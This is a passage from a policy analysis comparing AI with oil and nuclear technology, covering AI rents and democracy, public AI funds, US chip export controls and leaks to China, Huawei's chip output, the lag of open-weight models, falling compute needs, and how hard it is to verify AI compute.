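Another objection is that culture and institutions can withstand economic pressure. Drago and Laine answer that incentives usually outweigh both in the long run, and give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have the best weapons. When people learned to work iron, rulers could arm much larger armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. But such changes took generations, so they give little idea of how quickly a modern democracy would weaken.

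Drago and Laine also consider whether AI could make everyone so rich that none of this matters. They accept that abundance would help, but think people without power would have no lasting guarantee of a share. Their worry is reasonable, because the extra wealth would make it easier to be generous, as oil did in Equatorial Guinea, but would not force anyone to be.

Drago and Laine propose more democratic institutions, among other remedies, but doubt that these institutions would be stable by themselves, since people could lose influence while reforms were still under way. They also want developers to build decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful, though it is hard to see what that technology would be if AI could do every job better than people.

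### AI profits in countries with broad taxes

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They give oil's share as about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If all other taxes stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to grow about 3.3 times to reach the Norwegian share and 23 times to reach the Saudi one:

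required growth = (0.75 / 0.25) × (88.5 / 11.5) ≈ 23

Mass unemployment would speed this up, because income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of OECD revenue. But Norway shows that a government can get a large share of its revenue from one industry without becoming less democratic. If that share rose, a country would be more exposed to the problem, but its citizens would not necessarily have lost power.

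AI income also goes first to private companies, most of them in the United States. Most oil income did too before the nationalisations, and Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in that period. This is only partly reassuring, because the old oil companies earned their rents abroad, whereas AI companies can spend theirs on politics at home. In 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, an American campaign group, with more than $100 million.

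AI companies may not earn large rents for long. Oil from the best fields sells for far more than it costs to produce because such fields are scarce. AI developers compete with one another and with open-weight models, so much of the benefit could go to customers through lower prices. More of the rent might then go to the owners of scarce chips, electricity and land.

Voting also protects citizens in established democracies. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who contribute little through work, partly because they vote. The evidence on oil also suggests that existing democracies can cope with resource income, but it gives more cause for concern about authoritarian countries such as China. However, every oil state has still needed people to run its offices and serve in its army. If AI replaced them too, citizens could lose a source of power that even Saddam Hussein's subjects had,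 and the history of oil would be a poor guide to the consequences.

If foreign AI systems replaced workers in a country without major AI companies, its government would lose taxes on wages, and most of the profits would go abroad. For that country, the effect would be more like losing an industry than discovering oil.

### Public funds that own a share of AI

Several proposals would give the public a claim on AI profits before those profits become very large. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would transfer shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value to the fund each year, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. He estimated that every American adult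 could receive about $13,500 a year if company and land values doubled in a decade. In 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies for governments to consider.

Some governments have taken steps in this direction. President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though not specifically for AI. In December 2025, South Korea launched a fund of 150 trillion won, about $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. The fund is mainly industrial policy. Part of it is set aside for ordinary savers, but people with no savings cannot buy in. Norway's fund already owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and thousands of other companies, so Norwegians receive some of the profits from AI even though Norway has no leading AI developer. Poorer countries could do the same only if they had money to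 invest.

Norway owned its oil from the start, but a government that wants a stake in AI has to tax, buy or negotiate for it. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil became politically harmful when governments gained direct control of the income, a large state-run AI fund could create the problem it is meant to solve by giving governments similar control. Norway limits this danger by investing abroad and buying no more than 10 per cent of any company's voting shares. Automatic dividends like Alaska's would also leave politicians with less money to hand out as favours.

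Any such rules would be easier to agree on before the profits arrive, while nobody knows who will receive them. Even a well-designed fund would replace only people's lost income. Workers can strike if their employers or government treat them badly, but people who live on a dividend have nothing comparable to withhold.

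## American export controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the American government began to block sales to China of the chips best suited to training AI models. The nuclear and oil analogies lead to different forecasts of what would follow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has restricted sensitive equipment since the 1970s, so someone reasoning from nuclear technology would expect that a few sellers could withhold a scarce input for decades. Someone reasoning from oil would expect some chips to reach China anyway, and would expect the controls to push China into making its own and perhaps provoke it, as the American oil embargo of 1941 provoked Japan.

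### Why so few companies can make an AI chip

Making an AI chip takes design, lithography, fabrication and memory, and a few companies dominate each. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) puts Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 per cent. Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds billions of tiny switches, called transistors, on silicon discs.

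The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the pattern for each layer of circuits. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), compared with 193 nanometres for the best older machines. A factory can print finer patterns with an older machine by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and ruins more chips.

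The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights and feed them to the processor. If this memory is too slow, a powerful processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

A country without the right lithography machines cannot make up for them with more designers or more memory, so an embargo on one stage of production holds back the rest. American rules also apply abroad. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with them. TSMC therefore has to follow American rules in Taiwan. The United States still needs its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.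 The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced equipment.

### How the performance threshold works

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the slower versions in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and relied on a score for processing power:

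total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, so anyone sending an H100 to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The rule also covered chips that scored 2,400 or more if they had enough processing power per square millimetre, because companies could otherwise have sold larger numbers of small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does 148 trillion operations a second and scores 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the lower limit.

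The score measured a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory speed. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, and memory speed often matters most when a model is writing answers for users. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the American government required licences for them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. A limit on uranium enrichment is harder to exploit in this way, because it restricts the share of uranium-235, which is the property that makes the material dangerous.

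### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. A month later, in the last days of President Biden's term, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of some of the strongest closed models. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

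The administration also reversed its own ban on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips as strong as Nvidia's H200. BIS would now consider each application separately, provided the chip scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200 has the same score as the H100, with more and faster memory, so approved Chinese buyers could now get a chip with a score more than three times the 2023 limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeded both new limits. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that the recipient had adequate security and that an independent US laboratory had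 tested the chips.

Chinese companies could still rent more powerful chips in data centres abroad. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes its main provisions:

- Rented chips: exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence.
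- More countries: exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.
- The Diffusion Rule: BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the controls on model weights.

Twelve million points is about 760 H100s, roughly a fortieth of the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The rule therefore applies to customers long before they could train a frontier model. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary chose the five extra countries because they presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

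*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that, within weeks of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It also points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Leaks and China's share of computing power

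Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

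The ownership figure leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American rules. *Diversion and resale* estimates that by the end of 2025 these chips had the combined processing power of 660,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 per cent of the world's. Including them would bring China's share of the world total to roughly 8 per cent. For a later date, Nanos and colleagues put the diverted chips at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or about a million H100s if each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment.

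All these figures are uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because so much about the clusters is secret.

Many chips therefore still reach China despite the controls, as the oil case would suggest, but the controls withhold far more than the 1973 oil embargo did, when tankers could swap destinations. Even if 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China, it would have had only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The number of chips getting through would also have to keep growing to matter as much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so chips that evaded the controls two years ago are already a small part of it.

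The controls do not fully explain the American lead. IAPS attributes it partly to the enormous capital that the largest data centres require, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. China has also turned down chips that it could have bought.

Still, large sales could have changed the balance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

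### Huawei's attempt to replace Nvidia

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI computing power. This happened largely because official Nvidia sales had stopped. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
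|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's chip output provides less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. One reason is that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use the older type of ultraviolet lithography machine. SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits into the same area of Nvidia's newest chips.

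Much of Huawei's output so far has relied on foreign parts. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM, and half of the total will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

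Huawei can make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, but that is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's for running models than for training them. Epoch assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950 with fast memory costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, and moves data half as fast, so both offer the same memory speed per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically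 plausible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but it went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run.

Software was part of the problem there, and it may improve faster than the hardware. In this respect the embargo does speed up substitution, because Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix.

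It is harder to say how much the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking as a whole. The Chinese government set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, rejects the argument that selling China more Nvidia chips would slow Huawei down by taking its customers. It argues that Huawei is short of supply rather than customers, and that the Chinese government can always create demand by keeping American chips out.

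The point about supply also explains why the oil comparison has worked poorly here. Germany could replace imported oil with petrol made from its own coal, but the United States and its allies are withholding both the chips and the machines that China would need to make equally good ones. China has tried hard to develop substitutes, as the oil case would suggest, but its factories have not yet produced nearly enough of them.

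### The gap between models and the argument over scarcity

China's shortage of chips is much greater than its lag in models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. But Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 per cent. Both findings can be true, because when models improve quickly, a small difference in scores may represent several months of work.

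China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but it can stay this close partly because methods spread quickly and a developer can concentrate its chips on one important model. The chip shortage may do more harm after the model is built, when millions of customers want to use it at once. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices in China probably account for some of the difference.

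DeepSeek's success led some people to conclude that the controls had backfired. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model called R1, John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation". He argued that American restrictions had forced Chinese companies to find ways of training models with little computing power, and that China would have a powerful combination once it could also make its own leading chips.

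IAPS accepts that the restrictions pushed some Chinese companies towards efficiency but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost, but it came out more than a year later and benefited from better chips as well as better methods. When methods improve, developers generally use the savings to train larger models and serve more people, so they still want more chips. Governments and companies are buying as many AI chips as they can. IAPS argues that if scarcity helped, governments would tax chip imports and companies would sell the chips they had.

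This answers the claim that a shortage is good in itself, but Villasenor said only that a temporary one could leave China better placed later. His argument depends on how soon the shortage ends, and Epoch's forecasts suggest that it will last at least until 2030. American developers can also copy efficient methods that Chinese companies publish, which limits any lasting advantage for China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rule, so its success is partly evidence of how much computing power that rule still allowed.

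The evidence so far supports IAPS's view of the value of compute. But it also suggests that a chip embargo produces a lead of months in model quality, much less than people might expect from the difference in computing power.

### China's restrictions on rare earths

China could retaliate with an embargo of its own. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and electronics, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

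China imposed some of its export restrictions soon after American chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced the limits on memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, but this was mainly a response to President Trump's tariffs, so it is weak evidence of the effect of chip controls.

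The next exchange is clearer evidence of retaliation. At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign products containing Chinese material, much as the United States does with foreign chips. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce. China suspended its October measures for a year, and *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) suspended the American ownership rule for the same period.

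China's retaliation therefore got the United States to suspend one of its export controls. But the main American limits on chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in place, and so did China's licensing requirements for the first seven rare earths it restricted. These include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for missiles and electric cars.

The truce now depends on short extensions. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that both governments renewed it in November 2026. China's suspension of its October 2025 controls lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). A week after that extension, the American government announced its rule on rented chips, just before Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip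 export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. Yet on 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China may have wanted to protect the wider trade talks, and it can reconsider soon because both suspensions end in January.

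A mineral embargo can lead to substitution too. The American government bought its stake in the rare-earth producer MP Materials three months after China introduced the April 2025 licences. Other countries have rare-earth deposits and mainly lack the plants to refine them, so they should be able to replace Chinese supplies sooner than China can replace ASML's machines. China's threat is probably strongest now and will weaken if those plants open.

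### Forecasts that need more time

The controls have leaked and provoked retaliation, as the oil analogy suggested they would. A few governments have also kept China short of AI chips it badly wants for four years so far, as the nuclear analogy suggested they could. Whether they can do so for decades depends partly on American politics. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its lists over time, apart from exceptions such as the one for India, whereas the United States has banned, permitted and restricted chip exports in turn, sometimes changing course within a few months. The nuclear suppliers also had no company like Nvidia, for which China would be one of the largest markets in the world.

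Huawei's output in 2027 will show more clearly than its output so far whether China can replace restricted imports, because by then the company should have used up its stock of foreign memory chips. If production falls, that will support Epoch's account of the memory shortage. If production keeps doubling, either Chinese memory makers have improved faster than expected or much more foreign memory is getting past the controls.

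The effect of the controls on lithography will take longer to judge. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, partly with the help of former ASML employees, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. The Soviet Union copied the American bomb in four years, but it needed only a few bombs to begin with. A chip factory has to print millions of chips cheaply and with very few faults, and ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that could do this. Chinese engineers know that it can be done, which should save them time, but nobody outside the project can say how much.

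## How diffusion, control and verification differ across the three

American export controls have left China years behind in AI chips but only months behind in AI models. Chips and models spread so differently that each needs its own column in a comparison with fissile material and oil:

| | Fissile material | Oil | AI chips | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | Nine countries have bombs, and about 22 have at least a kilogram of weapon-usable material | About 100 countries produce it | Dozens of countries have some, but most are in the United States | A few companies have frontier models, and anyone can download open-weight ones |
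| Lag from first to second holder | Four years, from the first American bomb test to the first Soviet one | Very little: several countries had commercial production by about 1860 | More than four years: China's best chip is still slower than the H100 of 2022 | Weeks between leading companies, and roughly three to seven months for open-weight models |
| Does use consume it? | Reactors do, but stored bombs last for decades | Yes | No, but chips go out of date within years | No |
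| Can holders copy it? | No | No | Only a handful of factories can make more | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Main owners | Governments | State-owned companies | Private companies | Private companies, and anyone with a download |
| Improvement | The material never changes, but enrichment takes far less energy than in 1945 | Almost none | Computing power per dollar doubles every two to three years | The compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year |
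| What outsiders can observe | Reactors, large plants and stray particles | Wells, tankers and storage tanks | Large data centres | Almost nothing until someone releases the model |

AI chips resemble nuclear technology in how long a rival needs to catch up. Model weights differ from both nuclear technology and oil mainly because people can copy them.

### How far open-weight models lag

The leading AI companies catch up with one another within weeks. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on an index of general ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of that month, at 164.

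Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

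Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

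The lag between closed and open models matters most for abilities that people could misuse, such as hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured it in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months before it, at roughly half the cost. The simulation had no defenders, so it is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected networks.

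A model can be close to the frontier overall and still be well behind in hacking. Raschka put Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi, 95 days behind overall when it came out. But it scored 32.2 per cent on tests of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October Barry put GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, six to seven months behind in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but half a year is short for an organisation that has to replace old software.

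### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better methods and training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. To measure this, researchers can pick a level of ability, find the least compute any model used to reach it each year, and see how fast that amount fell. Their estimates vary enormously, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

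Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a fall of roughly two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold figure by weighting trends at several levels of ability, though the median trend is only 16-fold.

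Even the low estimates matter for governments that want to limit training. Suppose a certain ability requires a training run of 10^26 operations today, which takes about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. The number of chips needed to reach the same ability in the same time would fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14,500 | 7,250 |
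| Tenfold | 2,900 | 290 |
| Fiftyfold | 580 | 12 |

The American rule on rented chips applies above roughly 760 H100s. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a customer just below that limit could match today's frontier systems after about 19 months. If it falls twofold a year, that would take more than five years. The customer would still be behind the newest systems by then, but an ability such as helping someone design a pathogen would be dangerous anyway.

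Enrichment has also become more efficient, though much more slowly. Early gaseous diffusion plants used roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, and modern centrifuges use about 50. This helped Pakistan enrich uranium in a plant much smaller than those at Oak Ridge. The efficiency gain took decades, whereas AI developers would match it in under two years at the tenfold rate.

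Small developers may benefit less than these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that current models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 operations but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, people with few chips gain less from new methods, and limits on chips will stay effective for longer. But the study extrapolated its results to runs millions of times larger, so the finding is tentative.

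Epoch AI's article also stresses better data, including text written by a stronger model. In one early example, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for about 3 per cent of the compute. Companies that sell access to a frontier model may therefore be helping competitors train the next one.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards with a little more training.

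The weights are also easy to move and hide. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the top open models at about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it.

Even a model nobody has released is hard to get rid of. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves the weights at regular intervals. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors used its enrichment plant's records to compare the uranium the plant should have produced with the amount they could measure. Inspectors looking for copies of a model would have no such total to check against,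 because a computer file can be copied any number of times.

### Possession and adoption

Getting a technology is only part of being able to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were widely known by the 1920s, but few navies ever mastered them, because they needed expensive ships and pilots, deck crews and commanders trained for a new kind of warfare. Nuclear weapons were also expensive but required less reorganisation, so a poor government with enough determination could acquire them.

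Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the formula for strategic assets, applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding's explanation is that machine tools and standardised parts spread through many American industries, thanks to large numbers of ordinary engineers. He likewise expects countries to gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it first.

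A government that downloads a strong model therefore gains little until its ministries and companies have people who can use it. This is some reason to worry less about open models suddenly strengthening a rival state. It is less reassuring about criminals, because a small group of hackers can start using a model without reforming a bureaucracy. AI could also make adoption easier, since models that write software and carry out long tasks can do some of the work involved.

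### The case against the nuclear model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear-style controls are a poor fit for AI, for reasons that no treaty design would remove.

One difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Advocates of controls can answer that they want to restrict only the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford, but those runs produce the same models that hospitals and banks use. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a poison, and that it has no separate "mode" for harmful work.

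They contrast this with nuclear technology, where they see "hard lines" between peaceful and military use because they think bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. Both have peaceful uses. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recycle spent fuel for power stations, and research reactors have long used highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes. Röhrlich, the historian who showed that governments negotiated these lines, adds that they chose the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Negotiators could also agree on limits for AI, though they would have to revise them far more often.

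AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no input that can be kept from others the way plutonium or enriched uranium can. An export cartel works only if its members hold something that nobody else can get. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them in large numbers, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones.

Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, but suppliers could withhold the equipment and skill needed to enrich it or extract plutonium. Similarly, silicon is abundant, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero, who are sceptical of the nuclear comparison overall, agree that nuclear technology and AI both depend on finite physical inputs that few countries can produce.

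Still, chips are only partly excludable. Withholding them can keep a country from training the largest models or serving hundreds of millions of users, but it cannot keep a given ability out of reach for long if the compute needed for it keeps falling. It also does little to stop someone from running a model that already exists. AI Frontiers' best point is that governments have less reason to seek restricted chips if open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks such as logistics. The short lag of open-weight models supports this, although a country will still need many chips to use them on a large scale.

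The last objection is that AI gains strategic value gradually, as engines and aircraft did, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. Even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat the one that has it. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might be an exception, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Because each improvement in AI has some value, the case for a total ban is weaker but the case for partial controls is stronger. Keeping a rival a year behind in AI is worth something every year, whereas delaying a rival's bomb only postpones one large change. Some dangerous abilities also arrive in jumps. AISI measured some of its largest ever increases in hacking ability in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

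Critics of the nuclear model suggest alternatives. AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour instead of possession, as the superpowers did in a 1972 agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. These measures would be easier to agree on, but none would stop a person with an open-weight model from misusing it.

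### What outsiders can see

Oil is the easiest of the three to watch. Many storage tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so analysts can use shadows in satellite images to estimate how full the tanks are. Tankers that evade sanctions often switch off their transponders, but satellites can still photograph them.

Some nuclear facilities are easier to detect than others. Reactors give off heat, and reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect in the air. A centrifuge plant gives off very little and uses modest amounts of electricity, which is why Iran and North Korea could both build one in secret.

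A large data centre is more like a reactor. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 40 megawatts with their supporting equipment, so the site would need its own substation and rows of cooling units visible in satellite images. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that purchase records and power connections can help find the rest. But smuggled chips leave no such records, and governments are unlikely to open military sites to inspectors.

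Finding a data center does not show what its chips are doing, and more efficient training methods would make data centers harder to find. If developers could achieve the same capability with only 290 chips, those chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting traffic, but thinks a competent adversary might disguise it.

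An AI model is even harder to assess from outside. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and they cannot tell what it can do by looking at its weights. They have to test it, which requires access that the owner can refuse. Barnett therefore wants governments to require reports on new abilities and protect whistleblowers. He also mentions resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants, as an option.

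If countries could not trust any method of monitoring how AI chips are used, a crude alternative would be to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was disconnected. Inspectors could check this fairly easily at known sites, but everyone would lose the benefits of the models they already had.

### Whether analogies help at all

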